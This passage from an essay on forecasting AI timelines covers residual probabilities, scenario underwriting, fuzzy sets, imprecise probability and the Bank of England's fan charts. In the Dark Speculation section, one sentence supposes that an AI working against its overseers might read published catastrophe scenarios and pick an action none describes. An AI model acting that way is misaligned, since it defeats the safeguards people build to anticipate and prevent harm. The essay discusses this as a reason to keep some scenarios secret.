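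This assumes that past and future events are like random draws from the same large collection, which is reasonable for words in a text or butterflies in a net. Here the collection may be changing, and twenty events is a small sample. The estimate also depends on how she sorts the events. It is 100% if she describes them in so much detail that all twenty are unique, and zero if she sorts them into "more resources" and "better ideas", with several events in each. She can reduce this problem by using the same headings for the past events as for her own branches.

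The simplest method is to assume a constant yearly rate of jumps, as in the earlier example of a breakthrough with a 10% chance each year. In a 2025 online discussion, Kokotajlo suggested "Maybe like 8%/yr?" for a breakthrough that would produce superhuman coders (AI systems better than the best human programmers) after another year or two of work. At that rate, the chance of the breakthrough happening within five years is 1 − 0.92⁵, or about 34%.

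That is the chance of the breakthrough, and the coders would come only after further work. If that work takes one year, the breakthrough has to happen within the first four years for the coders to exist by the end of the fifth, and the chance of that is 28%. If it takes two years, the chance is 22%.

Kokotajlo's 8% is also only partly a residual, because it includes two ideas that already had names: "neuralese", in which a model reasons in strings of numbers that people can't read, and online learning, in which it continues to learn while in use. Only the "whatever" he added after them covers ideas that nobody had named, so a forecaster who already has branches for the other two should use a lower figure. He also made the guess before the speed-up of 2026, which he and his colleagues called very unexpected, so it works better as an example of the method than as a current forecast.

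In the same discussion, another participant put the chance at about 0.3% a year for 2025 to 2027, arguing that such ideas would require changes to model design that developers could not make quickly. Over those three years, 0.3% a year comes to about 1%, and 8% a year to 22%. AI Impacts' historical average of 0.1% per trend per year for large, robust jumps would give 0.3%, though it is for a different kind of event. The formula is the same in each case, and almost all of the disagreement is about the rate.

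A forecaster who settles on an average annual chance of 8% should still ask how sure she is of it. Suppose she thinks the annual chance is equally likely to be 16% or zero, with zero meaning that no such breakthrough exists. Her average is still 8%, but her five-year chance is 29%, compared with 34% if she were certain of the 8%. Over twenty years the gap widens to 48% against 81%, because she thinks there is a 50% chance that the breakthrough never comes.

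If these methods give her anything from 1% to over 50%, she has learned which of her assumptions the residual depends on, but not how large it is. A residual of zero would still be hard to defend, and the calculations give her readers something specific to dispute, such as whether language models belong in the count.

### Whether anyone can forecast an idea nobody has had

Some philosophers would reject all of these calculations. In *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), Karl Popper argued that we cannot predict the course of history because it depends strongly on the growth of knowledge, and we cannot scientifically predict what we will come to know. Anyone who could predict an invention in full would already have invented it. By this argument, an astronomer can predict where an asteroid will be in three centuries only by assuming that people will not disturb it, for example by mining it.

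People who apply Popper's argument to forecasts of technology add that any probability given to the residual, the possibilities nobody has named, is meaningless. They might ask what could justify a 1% chance that somebody will invent something better than roads. They also think that, since the probabilities must add up to 100%, a forecaster who can't give the residual a number can't give the named branches numbers either.

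The usual reply is that we can often forecast how frequently new things appear without knowing what they will be. A patent office decides how many examiners to hire without knowing what next year's inventors will invent. A software company sets aside staff to repair faults nobody has found yet. Popper allowed some predictions about society, such as an economist's prediction of what will follow under stated conditions. Critics of the argument also point out that most people think it sensible to discuss how likely a full-scale war between two nuclear powers is, even though nobody has seen one.

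Popper's defenders can answer that nuclear war, though unprecedented, has a known explanation, while an unknown idea has neither a precedent nor an explanation. They can add that the patent office has thousands of applications to count, while AI has had perhaps a handful of important surprises. I think the reply about frequencies answers the claim that the residual can have no number, but with so few cases the number will be rough. The forecaster would also know only how often such surprises happen, and nothing else about them.

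*Beyond Uncertainty* (2021), by the philosophers Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson, examines how people can expect surprises without knowing what they will be. People don't choose which possibilities they are unaware of, and each new one surprises them, but they seem to learn which situations are likely to bring such surprises. A traveller in an unfamiliar country expects to meet customs she has never heard of, and expects far fewer at home, though she can't name any in advance. By the same reasoning, a forecaster should keep a larger residual for the next ten years than for the next one, and a larger one in a field where recent lists of possibilities have failed.

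Steele and Stefánsson also distinguish two ways a person's awareness can grow. In refinement, she notices a distinction within a possibility she had already considered, as when the forecaster realises that "limits on compute" could mean too few chips or too little electricity. In expansion, she discovers a possibility outside everything she had considered. A row for "something not on the list" makes every expansion look like a refinement, because that row technically included the new possibility all along. But she had no beliefs about that possibility beyond the row's total, which causes problems when she tries to use the residual.

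A residual probability, held for possibilities nobody has named, is hard to turn into a forecast with dates. Suppose a forecaster's named branches, taken together, give AI a 50% chance of reaching some target by 2034, and she holds a residual of 10%. An unforeseen method could bring the date forward, and an unforeseen obstacle could push it back. If everything in the residual led to arrival by 2034, her overall chance would be 55%, and if nothing in it did, 45%. With a residual of 30%, the limits would be 65% and 35%. Many forecasters would spread the residual over the years in the same proportions as the named branches, but that gives 50% again, as if there were no residual. Assuming a constant yearly rate of surprises doesn't solve this, because it estimates when a surprise might occur but not how it would change the date of AI's arrival.

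The consequences of an unnamed possibility are even harder to plan for. A company can prepare for a chip shortage by ordering early, but it can't work out what to order from a 10% chance of "something else". It can only take general precautions, such as holding more cash or signing shorter contracts.

New evidence raises a similar difficulty. To revise her probabilities by Bayes' rule, the forecaster needs to know how likely the evidence was under each branch, including the residual. Suppose a laboratory reports a result that was only 2% likely under her named branches, which together hold 90% of her probability. If the result was also 2% likely under the residual, the residual stays at 10%, but if it was 20% likely, the residual rises to 53%. She can't tell which figure is right, because "something not on the list" is too unspecific to imply how likely the result was. She can still compare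 the named branches with one another, since the ratio between two of their probabilities doesn't involve the residual. Philosophers have proposed rules for sharing out probability, but these apply only once somebody has named the new possibility.

### Dark speculation

One way to reduce these problems is to move possibilities from the residual onto the list, where they can have dates and consequences. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes a procedure for doing this with AI catastrophes. It divides them into those that people have observed, those that people have only imagined, and those that "God alone knows". Scenario writers move events from the last group into the imagined one, and insurance underwriters then estimate how likely and costly each event would be.

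Their model is an exercise from terrorism insurance. In its 2024 request for data, the US Terrorism Risk Insurance Program asked insurers to suppose that a car bomb had spread radioactive caesium over part of Atlanta. The request gave the street corner, the time, the amount of explosive and the wind direction. Insurers had to estimate their losses from property damage, interrupted business and the medical costs of injured workers. They could not look up past claims because no such attack had happened in any city.

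Carpenter and colleagues would turn this into a repeated process:

1. An agency, which could be a public body, a non-profit or an insurer, writes a detailed account of one AI catastrophe. It sets out the sequence of events, the people and AI systems involved, and what each of them does.
2. A separate group of underwriters estimates the chance of the catastrophe over a given period and the losses if it happens.
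3. Meanwhile, the underwriters update their estimates for the kinds of harm that have already occurred.
4. The agency combines the estimates for imagined and observed events into one figure for the risk.
5. It publishes the account and the revised figure.
6. It writes another account, and the process begins again.

The Atlanta exercise mainly asked for losses. Estimating the probability is an addition, and it is harder than estimating losses. The chance of a bomb at a particular corner at eleven o'clock on a particular morning is practically zero, so the underwriters have to price the whole class of similar attacks, which means deciding which details matter. Carpenter and colleagues raise this question but don't settle it. Accounts in different categories must also describe different events, or the total will count some events twice.

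The expected annual loss is the expected number of events per year multiplied by the average loss. Suppose that known kinds of AI accident cost $100 million a year. The writers then describe two catastrophes from different categories. The underwriters give one a 1% yearly chance and a loss of $40 billion, and the other a 0.1% chance and a loss of $100 billion. These add $400 million and $100 million, raising the estimate to $600 million a year. Suppose an analyst who relies on experience would have had a 25% chance of thinking of each catastrophe anyway. Her estimate would average $225 million. Most of the benefit in this example comes from having the events on the list, even if the underwriters' numbers are rough.

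The underwriters have no actual losses to check their estimates against. Carpenter and colleagues assume that the errors average out to zero and so add uncertainty to the total without biasing it. That assumption is optimistic, since a vivid story could push every underwriter's estimate in the same direction.

The proposal has the writers and underwriters work separately because people who have spent weeks inventing a catastrophe may come to find it likely, while underwriters who had no part in the story can be more sceptical. In the mathematical model, this separation corrects exaggerated fears if the underwriters' scrutiny improves quickly enough as the imagined disaster gets larger. If the underwriters are as frightened as the writers, one extreme account could raise the total risk estimate enough to trigger a ban or delay that the true risk doesn't justify. This is more likely in the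 early rounds, when there are few other estimates to balance the extreme one.

The accounts are also meant to help prevent the disasters they describe. Carpenter and colleagues favour stories with at least one turning point, where a different action by a person or machine would have prevented the disaster. In one of their examples, a terrorist uses an AI system to help produce a nerve agent and releases it on the New York subway. Officials who had read the story could arrange to be alerted to suspicious requests to AI systems and then check the laboratories where someone might make the agent. Listing only "misuse of AI" would not point to either measure.

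The same division of labour could serve AI timelines, with some changes. Writers would describe a course of events that breaks a trend, and forecasters who had not written it would estimate its chance of happening each year and how far it would move the date. Individual scenarios such as *AI 2027* already provide some of these descriptions, but Carpenter and colleagues consider existing efforts too unsystematic. They have not tried their own process on AI, and say the best way to find out whether it is useful is to run it.

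In the model, another round is worthwhile as long as its expected benefit exceeds the cost of writing and underwriting. It is hard to decide when to stop because that benefit depends on events nobody has imagined yet. The Good–Turing estimate could give a rough guide. If several teams working separately produce 20 accounts, and six of these each describe a kind of catastrophe found in no other account, the next account has about a 30% chance of describing a new kind. When that figure approaches zero, the teams have described nearly everything they can imagine, but they may all have missed the same possibilities.

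Carpenter and colleagues recommend varied teams for this reason, but accept that there will be events none of the teams anticipates. Their risk figure excludes those events, so a forecaster who uses it has to add her own estimate of the remaining risk. They warn that she may set this estimate too low, because working through so many imagined disasters could make her overconfident. An AI system working against its overseers would add to the problem if it could read what the teams had published, since it might choose an action that none of the accounts describes. Carpenter and colleagues therefore suggest keeping some accounts secret, although this would make it harder for teams to learn from one another.

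## Choosing between ranges, probability curves, fuzzy sets and scenarios

Once a forecaster has listed her branches and given them probabilities, she has to decide how to write the forecast down. The forecaster in the first section thought AI was equally likely to reach its target around 2029, if current methods keep working, or around 2045, if research stalls first. The table shows this belief in seven forms.

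| Form | Her belief in this form | What it keeps | What it drops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% range | 2028 to 2048 | The outer dates | The gap between the branches |
| Single-peaked curve | Centre 2037, standard deviation 8.5 years | The mean and the overall spread | The gap, and half the chance of arrival by 2030 |
| Two-peaked curve | Humps at 2029 and 2045, each holding 50% | The dates, the odds and the gap | Causes and consequences |
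| Fuzzy number | "Around 2032", from 2027 to 2045 | A rough centre with soft edges | The gap and the odds |
| Set of probability curves | Two humps, with 30% to 70% in the early one | The gap, and her doubt about the odds | A single probability for each date |
| Scenarios with probabilities | "Methods keep working", 50%; "Research stalls", 50% | Causes, consequences and odds | Exact dates, unless each story has its own range |
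| Scenarios without probabilities | The same two stories | Causes and consequences | The odds |

### Ranges and curves

Most readers would assume the middle of her 80% range is the most likely part, but she assigns only about a 1% probability to the five years from 2032 to 2037. She could prevent this by stating the range in two pieces, from late 2027 to early 2030 and from 2040 to 2050. Together they also contain 80% of her probability, but they cover about 13 years, compared with 20 for the single range.

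A bell curve with the same mean and spread as her belief is more misleading than the range because it expresses the error as specific probabilities. It assigns a 22% chance to arrival between 2032 and 2037, and a 21% chance to arrival by 2030, which she believes has a 42% chance.

The two-peaked curve represents all these figures correctly, but readers can misread it. Her most likely year is 2029, her median is 2032 and her mean is 2037, so a journalist who asks for her "central estimate" could print any of the three. The peak at 2029 is four times as tall as the one at 2045 because the early dates are closer together. Someone who compares heights instead of areas will think she considers the early branch more likely.

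The curve also doesn't show why there are two humps. A colleague might draw the same curve because he expects either steady progress or a treaty that halts research until the 2040s. A company preparing for his second hump would follow the treaty negotiations, while one preparing for hers would look for signs that the methods were failing.

### Fuzzy sets and degrees of possibility

Some forecasters prefer not to give probabilities and say only "around 2032". In 1965 Lotfi Zadeh proposed fuzzy sets as a way to do mathematics with such phrases. A fuzzy set gives each year a degree of membership between 0 and 1, whereas an ordinary set either contains a year or doesn't. Zadeh later treated these degrees as measures of how possible each outcome is, and Didier Dubois and Henri Prade developed the idea into possibility theory.

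Suppose someone restates the forecaster's median as "around 2032" and gives each year a possibility that rises in a straight line from 0 in 2027 to 1 in 2032, then falls in a straight line to 0 in 2045. The year 2028 is one-fifth of the way up, so its possibility is 0.2. The possibility is 0.6 for 2030 and 8/13, or about 0.62, for 2037.

Possibilities, unlike probabilities, don't have to add up to 1. The possibility of a group of years is the highest value in the group, so "2030 or earlier" also has a possibility of 0.6. Dubois and Prade pair possibility with a second number, necessity, which is 1 minus the possibility of the opposite. "2035 or earlier" has a possibility of 1, because it includes 2032. Its opposite, "2036 or later", has a possibility of 0.69, so the necessity of "2035 or earlier" is 0.31. On a common reading, necessity and possibility are the lower and upper limits on a probability,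 so the chance of arrival by 2035 is between 31% and 100%, and the chance of arrival by 2030 is between 0 and 60%.

Possibility theory represents ignorance better than a single probability curve does. If someone who knows nothing about the date spreads her probability evenly over the next fifty years, she is claiming a 20% chance for each decade. If she instead gives every year a possibility of 1, the probability for each decade can be anywhere from 0 to 100%, which accurately reflects how little she knows.

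"Around 2032" still describes the two-branch belief poorly. It makes 2037 three times as possible as 2028, although the forecaster thinks 2028 is about eighteen times as likely as 2037. It also rules out every year from 2045 onwards, although she gives those years a quarter of her probability. A fuzzy number has a single peak by definition, so it merges the branches just as the bell curve does.

A more general fuzzy set can have two peaks. The forecaster could draw a triangle for each branch and take the higher value in each year, which would restore the gap between them. But both triangles would reach 1 whatever probability she gave each branch, so another forecaster who gave the early branch 70% could draw the same picture.

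Soft edges don't help with unanticipated developments either. If the forecaster is judging routes to AGI instead of dates, a route she hasn't listed has no degree of possibility. She can add "something not on the list", but then she has to grade it. If she gives it a possibility of 1, the necessity of every listed route falls to 0, so she can no longer say that any of them has even a small minimum chance. If she gives it 0.1, she is claiming that unlisted routes have a probability of at most 10%, and she has to defend that residual like any other.

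### Sets of probability curves

A single curve can't show that the forecaster's even chance was a shaky estimate. Supporters of imprecise probability, which the statistician Peter Walley set out at length in 1991, would let her use every curve she finds reasonable. If she accepts any probability from 30% to 70% for the early branch, her probability of arrival by 2030 ranges from 25% to 59%.

The set shows which of her conclusions are firm and which are fragile. Her median is unreliable because it moves from about 2030 to about 2043 as the early branch's probability falls from 70% to 30%. But every curve in the set gives only 1% or 2% to the years from 2032 to 2037, so she can be confident that those years are unlikely even if she is unsure of the early branch's probability.

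Walley interpreted the ends of such a range as betting prices. A forecaster with a range of 25% to 59% would pay up to 25 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if AI arrives by 2030, would sell one for 59 cents or more, and would do neither at prices in between. Adam Elga argued in 2010 that this reluctance can cost her money. Someone might offer her a bet that wins $15 in the early branch and loses $10 in the stall, then a second bet with the branches reversed. If her range for each branch is 30% to 70%, the average result of either bet lies between a $2.50 loss and a $7.50 gain, so she may refuse both. Taking both would have earned her $5 in either branch.

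Defenders of imprecise probability answer that she should judge the two bets as a package, and that she will accept both if she knows they are coming. That is harder when offers arrive unannounced, as they usually do in business and politics. She also has to explain why her range stops at 30% and 70%. If she avoids the question by widening the range to 0 to 100%, ordinary evidence can't narrow it, because a probability that starts at 0 or 100% stays there.

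### The cost of rounding

Officials often use words where a forecaster would use numbers. American intelligence analysts have a standard scale on which "unlikely" means a chance of 20% to 45%. Both the forecaster's 42% for arrival by 2030 and the bell curve's 21% would be "unlikely", so a reader who saw only that word could not tell whether somebody had merged her branches into a single curve.

In *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (2018), Friedman, Baker and colleagues measured how this kind of rounding affects accuracy. They used 888,328 forecasts from a geopolitical forecasting tournament, where participants gave numerical probabilities for events such as elections and conflicts. They replaced each probability with the midpoint of a broader category, such as those intelligence analysts use, and compared the accuracy of the two versions. Rounding consistently made the forecasts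 less accurate, and the best forecasters lost the most accuracy. The loss did not depend on extreme probabilities or on a particular scoring method.

Rounding the participants' forecasts made them less accurate, so their exact numbers were not just false precision. This is good evidence that people can make finer distinctions than "likely" and "unlikely" about politics, even without known odds or many statistics. It is weaker evidence about AI in the 2040s, because most of the tournament's questions closed within about a year and participants could learn from their results. Nobody has yet had that practice with twenty-year forecasts of AI.

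### How the Bank of England drew its fan charts

The Bank of England has publicly tried more of these forms than almost any other institution. Its Monetary Policy Committee, which sets British interest rates, began publishing fan charts in the 1990s. These charts show the recent path of inflation as a line and its possible future paths as shaded bands that widen with time.

In 2023 the Bank asked Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, to review its forecasting. His review, *Forecasting for monetary policy making and communication at the Bank of England* (2024), describes how the Committee made the charts. The centre was the mode, the inflation rate it thought most likely. The spread was based on the Bank's forecast errors since 2004, with less weight on those of 2020, and the Committee could widen or narrow it. Members then added a skew if they thought inflation was more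 likely to fall on one side of the centre.

For example, suppose the mode for inflation is 2% and the spread is 1 percentage point below the mode and 1.5 points above it. The Bank's method joins half of a narrow bell curve to half of a wider one. Inflation then has a 60% chance of ending above the mode, the mean is 2.4%, and the chance of inflation above 5% is about 2.7%.

Taken literally, this curve implies that inflation has less than a one in ten million chance of exceeding 10%, which the Bank did not claim. Its coloured bands covered 90 outcomes in every 100, and it said only that the other ten could lie anywhere outside them. Those ten were a kind of residual: the Bank gave their total probability but did not specify how that probability was distributed.

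The method always produces a probability curve with one peak. If the Committee thought that a war would either end within weeks or cut off gas supplies for years, it could widen the fan and tilt it upwards, but it could not show two peaks. The middle of the fan might then be an outcome that no member expected.

The fan also rested on assumptions that the Committee didn't choose. By convention, the central forecast took interest rates from financial markets and government policy from official announcements. In August 2022 it therefore assumed that the government would do nothing about soaring energy bills, which hardly anyone believed. The result was a forecast of high inflation and a long recession. Bernanke gives two similar cases, including a February 2021 forecast of high unemployment that assumed the end of a wage-support scheme most people expected to continue. In such cases, the fan's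 spread measured the uncertainty of a forecast that the Committee itself may not have believed.

### How the charts fared

In *The Bernanke Review*, Aikman and Barwell collected 28 responses to Bernanke's report, several by former members of the Committee. Kate Barker, who served from 2001 to 2010, recalls that in the early 2000s the economist Ken Wallis criticised the inflation charts as biased and too wide. In the financial crisis of 2008, the economy moved in ways that the charts had shown as fairly improbable.

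The Committee responded by widening the fans. Barker says that while she was a member, it never seemed the right time to narrow them again. She thinks the weakness was that nobody had really considered how past shocks might relate to future ones. Past errors show how wrong a forecaster tends to be under the conditions in which she made them, so the fan is narrow after a calm decade, even if a crisis is about to begin. Putting less weight on 2020 was meant to stop one pandemic from widening every fan for years afterwards, but it also reduced the effect of a real surprise on the record of errors.

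The next large miss began in 2021. Inflation reached 11.1% in October 2022, far above the Bank's forecast from a year earlier. Economics Observatory's *Why did the Bank of England need a review* attributes part of the error to the Bank's early belief that the rise would be temporary, which probably came from too much confidence that the public would keep expecting low inflation. In *Central reservations*, Alan Taylor (2026), a current member of the Committee, puts more weight on events. He cites the Bank's own evaluation, which found that much of the error at the peak came from the rise in energy prices after Russia invaded Ukraine and from other global causes. If the staff had known those prices in advance, their models would have predicted much of the inflation.

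Bernanke found that other central banks and private forecasters had done about as badly as the Bank, so he saw little reason to single it out. *Forecasting for monetary policy* (2025) also concludes that the Bank's inflation forecasts remained accurate relative to common benchmarks, despite large errors. These comparisons show that the Bank was not unusually bad at forecasting, but its fan charts could still have been too narrow, because every forecaster in the comparison could have missed the same shock.

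Bernanke recommended abolishing the charts, mainly because of how the Committee adjusted them. He sat in on its meetings and concluded that the changes in width and skew had little or no basis in data, so the charts gave a false sense of precision. The charts for inflation, growth and unemployment were also inconsistent with each other. A change to one should have changed the others, but working out the links would have taken hundreds of simulations. Journalists rarely printed the charts, and most of the people he interviewed from the media and financial markets thought the charts communicated little. He proposed replacing them with a record of past forecast errors, a description of the risks in words, and alternative scenarios.

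Aikman and Barwell quote an unnamed economist who thinks the Committee would have made the same decisions in 2021 with either fan charts or scenarios, because it had misjudged the state of the economy. This is probably right about the decisions, but the choice of format matters more to people outside the Committee, who have to work out how sure it is.

### Scenarios in place of the fan

The Bank of England (2024) accepted all of Bernanke's recommendations on the day he published them, but left open whether scenarios could fully replace fan charts. In *Central bank communications and uncertainty*, Clare Lombardelli (2025), the deputy governor for monetary policy, said that fan charts do little to help people understand how and why the economy might depart from the forecast, whereas a scenario specifies the forces at work. She added that a scenario's main lessons are often about direction,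 even though the Bank calculates it in numbers.

The change has been gradual. *Monetary policymaking at the Bank of England in uncertain times* (Dhami, Goldby and colleagues, 2025) announced that the Bank would keep fan charts "for now" but base them only on past forecast errors. The Committee would describe the balance of risks in words instead of adjusting the fans to show it.

In April 2026, after war in the Middle East had disrupted oil and gas shipments, the Bank went further and published three scenarios for the next three years, A, B and C, with no central forecast. In *Remaining anchored*, Bailey (2026), the Bank's governor, confirmed that the Committee had not given them probabilities and said that this would not become the norm. The scenarios combined assumptions about how far energy prices would rise and how strongly workers and firms would respond by raising wages and other prices.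 In scenario A, the mildest, inflation peaked at a little over 3.5% at the end of 2026, according to Reuters (2026).

Taylor later placed the scenarios on a grid with two more: T, which he added to follow the assumptions of a traditional central forecast, and M, which he took from a speech by Megan Greene, another member of the Committee. The labels below for the responses are less technical than his.

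| Energy prices | No further response from wages and prices | Moderate response | Strong response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the futures markets | A | T | |
| Stay high for longer | | B | M |
| Rise much further | | | C |

The published scenarios lie on the diagonal, so both uncertain factors get worse together from A to B to C. Comparing A with C therefore doesn't show how much of the difference comes from energy and how much from wages. Taylor filled in all nine cells and found that energy prices accounted for most of the differences in the first year, while the response of wages and prices mattered more in the second and third. Diagonal scenarios can still be reasonable if large energy shocks set off wage rises, as he thinks they may.

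In July, the Bank of England returned to publishing a central forecast, alongside a milder and a more severe scenario. Its *Monetary Policy Report* (2026) for that month said that the three projections did not reflect the full distribution of risks, and that the risks to inflation were tilted upwards. Energy prices then rose further, and by November the Bank had raised its forecast for inflation at the end of 2027 from 2.1% to 4.0%, according to TNOnline's *BoE eleva projeções de inflação e crescimento do Reino Unido* (2026). The July report was right about the direction of the risk, but the phrase "tilted upwards" alone doesn't show whether the Committee had considered a revision of that size quite likely or almost impossible.

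### What the critics say

Several contributors to Aikman and Barwell's collection thought that Bernanke had abandoned numbers too readily. Aikman objected on grounds of accountability. If a fan chart gives a band a 30% chance, anyone can check over many years whether inflation fell within it about 30% of the time. Scenarios without probabilities can't be tested this way, because the Bank can always say that a scenario was only an illustration.

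Barwell objects that a committee needs the mean as well as the mode. When the risks lie mostly on one side, interest rates should reflect the probability-weighted average of all outcomes. If inflation has an 80% chance of being 2% and a 20% chance of being 7%, the mode is 2%, exactly on the Bank's target, but the mean is 3%. A scenario in which inflation reaches 7% would show the Committee the danger, but not how far to move rates. Barwell would have put more work into estimating the fan properly, since doing so forces members to think about what matters.

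Charles Goodhart, another former member of the Committee, argues that choosing a few scenarios is even more arbitrary than adjusting a fan chart, because the number of possible scenarios is huge. Goodhart, cited by Taylor, also warns against using an odd number of scenarios, because people tend to assume that the middle one is the forecast. In April the middle one was B, which the Committee had not presented as central.

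Barker takes a middle position. She thinks the old charts had probably outlived their usefulness and that scenarios have an advantage, because a fan chart mixes different kinds of uncertainty. The Committee may be unsure how the effects of a past shock will develop, how a known future event such as an election will end, or what new shocks will come. Scenarios suit the election well, but she argues that a fan chart suits the past shock, because its effects vary by degree. Neither helps much with shocks nobody has thought of, so she considers it empty to announce that "this is a particularly uncertain time for forecasting".

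Taylor defends the fan chart by arguing that removing it doesn't remove the uncertainty: "Even if one takes out the fan chart, the fan is still there." He says the same of the central forecast, because economists build each scenario by changing something in a baseline. If the baseline is wrong, the scenarios will contain the same error. He suggests keeping both and telling the public roughly how likely the scenarios are.

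His claim about baselines holds for a central bank, which runs every scenario through models built around one view of the economy. It applies less well to the two-branch forecast, because neither branch departs from a central case and the date halfway between them describes a future the forecaster doesn't expect. She can give both branches probabilities without having a baseline.

### Scenario sets for AI

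The Centre for Future Generations and the OECD have both published scenarios for AI without assigning them probabilities. The Centre, a think tank in Brussels, published five in 2025: a rapid take-off, a plateau, an arms race between states, a world dominated by a few large companies, and one in which diplomacy brings AI under international control. The OECD has four for the period to 2030, in which progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates.

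The Forecasting Research Institute repeatedly surveys a group of specialists, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), and has asked them to assign probabilities to three scenarios for 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a useful assistant but doesn't transform the economy. In the rapid scenario, it outperforms any human software engineer and does years of research in days or weeks. The moderate scenario lies between them. In the first results, from late 2025, the average expert gave about 28% to the slow scenario and 23% to the rapid one, which leaves roughly half for the moderate one.

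| Set | Number of scenarios | What varies | Probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centre for Future Generations | 5 | Speed of progress, and who controls AI | No |
| OECD | 4 | Speed of progress | No |
| LEAP | 3 | Speed of progress | Yes |

The OECD and LEAP sets each distinguish their scenarios only by how fast AI progresses. This makes them easy to compare with a measure such as METR's time horizon, but they leave out much of what a government would want to prepare for. Rapid progress under an international agreement and rapid progress during an arms race would both count as "rapid". The Centre's set distinguishes the two, but its scenarios are harder to assign probabilities to because they overlap. For example, an arms race could lead to a take-off, and a few companies could dominate during a plateau.

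A grid like Taylor's would fix the overlap. Combining three speeds of progress with three answers to who controls AI would give a forecaster nine cells, and any future would fall into exactly one. She could then give the cells probabilities that add up to 100%. Readers would have to follow nine stories instead of five, which is presumably why the Bank published only the diagonal.

LEAP avoids overlap more simply, by asking which of the three worlds reality will most closely resemble. Every possible future then belongs to one of them, so the probabilities add up to 100% with no residual category. Unanticipated developments are also sorted into the nearest world. Suppose AI in 2030 is superb at mathematics and biology but so unreliable in ordinary offices that few firms use it. The panel would have to call this slow, moderate or rapid, and whichever it chose, the record would not show that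 nobody had anticipated the most important feature of 2030.

LEAP's set also has an odd number of scenarios, so Goodhart's warning applies to it. An expert who is unsure may choose the moderate world as a safe answer. Someone with the two-branch belief should put most of her probability on the slow and rapid worlds. The panel's average doesn't show whether many members hold this belief. If half the panel gave the rapid world 46% and the other half gave it 0%, the average would still be 23%.

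### The case against numbers

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor consider three ways to justify a probability that AI will destroy humanity. The first is to count similar past cases, as insurers do, but there are no past cases of AI doing this. The second is to calculate the probability from a theory, as astronomers do for asteroid impacts, but nobody has such a theory for AI. The third is personal judgement, and they see no reason why a government should restrict what people do based on somebody's guess, however precise it looks.

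They add that good results on other questions don't show that a forecaster is good at judging rare disasters. Some arithmetic supports this. Suppose one forecaster gives a catastrophe a 1% chance each year and another gives it 0.1%. The first forecast implies about a 90% chance of ten years without a catastrophe, and the second about 99%. If none occurs in that time, the evidence favours the second forecaster by a factor of only 1.1, although their estimates differ by a factor of ten.

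One reply is that a government can't avoid judging how likely a danger is. A government that does nothing is treating the danger as too unlikely to justify action, and it would be better to state that judgement openly so that others can challenge it. Friedman and colleagues' results are also evidence against dismissing personal judgement altogether. Narayanan and Kapoor can accept both points and still object to a figure such as 3%. They recommend policies that make sense across a wide range of estimates, which is close to what a supporter of imprecise probability would advise.

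Their argument is also about extinction, and it is less persuasive for AI timelines. A catastrophe that hasn't happened gives forecasters almost nothing to learn from, but AI reaches smaller milestones every few months. People can check forecasts of test scores, revenue or the length of task that a model can complete within a year or two. Those results are more useful for judging the forecaster's early branch than her stall, since nobody can test her views on the 2040s for a long time.

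### The case against stories

A weakness of scenarios is that added detail makes them more convincing but less probable. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman demonstrated this in 1983 with professional forecasters. They asked one group how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations the following year, and another how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two countries would then break off relations. The second group gave higher probabilities, even though any future with both an invasion and a break in relations is also a future with a break in relations.

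Stories about AI usually have many more steps. If each turning point in a scenario has an 80% chance given the ones before it, the whole sequence has a 33% chance with five turning points and an 11% chance with ten. A reader who finds every step plausible may conclude that the outcome is likely, and most readers won't have seen an equally detailed account of the alternatives. The reception of *AI 2027* suggests that a warning from the writers isn't enough to prevent this.

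Defenders of scenarios can answer that scenarios are meant to find reasons why an event might happen, not to serve as forecasts. The invasion of Poland helped Tversky and Kahneman's forecasters by supplying a reason for a break that the first group may not have thought of. Without such a reason, the first group's estimate may even have been too low. The probability belongs to the whole class of similar events, as with the car bomb in Atlanta, and the mistake is to attach it to the story.

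For her stall branch, the forecaster might describe a collapse in investment in 2028, a decade of small budgets and a new method from an academic laboratory in 2041. But her 50% covers every future in which current methods stop producing progress, including those in which investment never collapses or a company develops the new method. She should settle on that figure before she writes the story, describe the early branch in as much detail as the stall, and print the 50% beside the stall branch's definition.

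## Combining distinct possibilities into one forecast

A forecaster who has assigned probabilities to her branches often also needs a single curve, for example to answer a survey or compare her forecast with a colleague's. Some ways of merging the branches preserve them, while others produce a date that neither predicts.

### The mixture formula

To keep the branches, she multiplies each branch's curve by the probability of that branch and adds the results. For two branches the formula is

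*p*(*t*) = *w*₁*p*₁(*t*) + *w*₂*p*₂(*t*)

Here *p*₁(*t*) and *p*₂(*t*) are the heights of the two curves at date *t*, in probability per year. The weights *w*₁ and *w*₂ are the probabilities of the branches and sum to 1. The result is called a mixture. Each further branch adds another term, and so does the residual if she is willing to give it a curve.

The forecaster with the two branches gives each a weight of 0.5. Her early curve is centred on 2029 with a standard deviation of 1 year, so it peaks at about 40% per year and contributes 20% per year to the mixture at that point. The stall curve is centred on 2045 with a standard deviation of 4 years, so it peaks at 10% per year and contributes 5%. At 2037 the early curve is practically zero and the stall curve is at 1.35% per year, so the mixture is at about 0.7% per year.

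The mean of the mixture is 2037, the weighted average of the two centres. The mixture's variance, the square of its standard deviation, is the sum of two parts, which *Context-dependent representation of within- and between-model uncertainty* (Howerton, Runge and colleagues, 2023) sets out for combining models of epidemics. The first is the average variance within the branches, (1 + 16)/2 = 8.5. The second is the variance of the branches' centres, which are each 8 years from the mean, so it is 8² = 64. The total variance is 72.5, so the standard deviation is about 8.5 years.

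Nearly nine-tenths of that variance comes from not knowing which branch she is in. If she found out, her standard deviation would fall to either 1 year or 4 years, depending on the branch. Evidence about whether current methods are failing is therefore much more useful to her than a better estimate of the date within either branch.

### What a single bell curve loses

A single bell curve with the same mean and standard deviation as the mixture fills in the gap between the humps. The two forecasts also change very differently if AI still hasn't reached the target by 2033.

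| | Two branches | One bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| Probability per year around 2037 | 0.7% | 4.7% |
| Mean date, if nothing has arrived by 2033 | 2045 | 2041 |
| Chance of arrival in the year after that | 0.2% | 6% |

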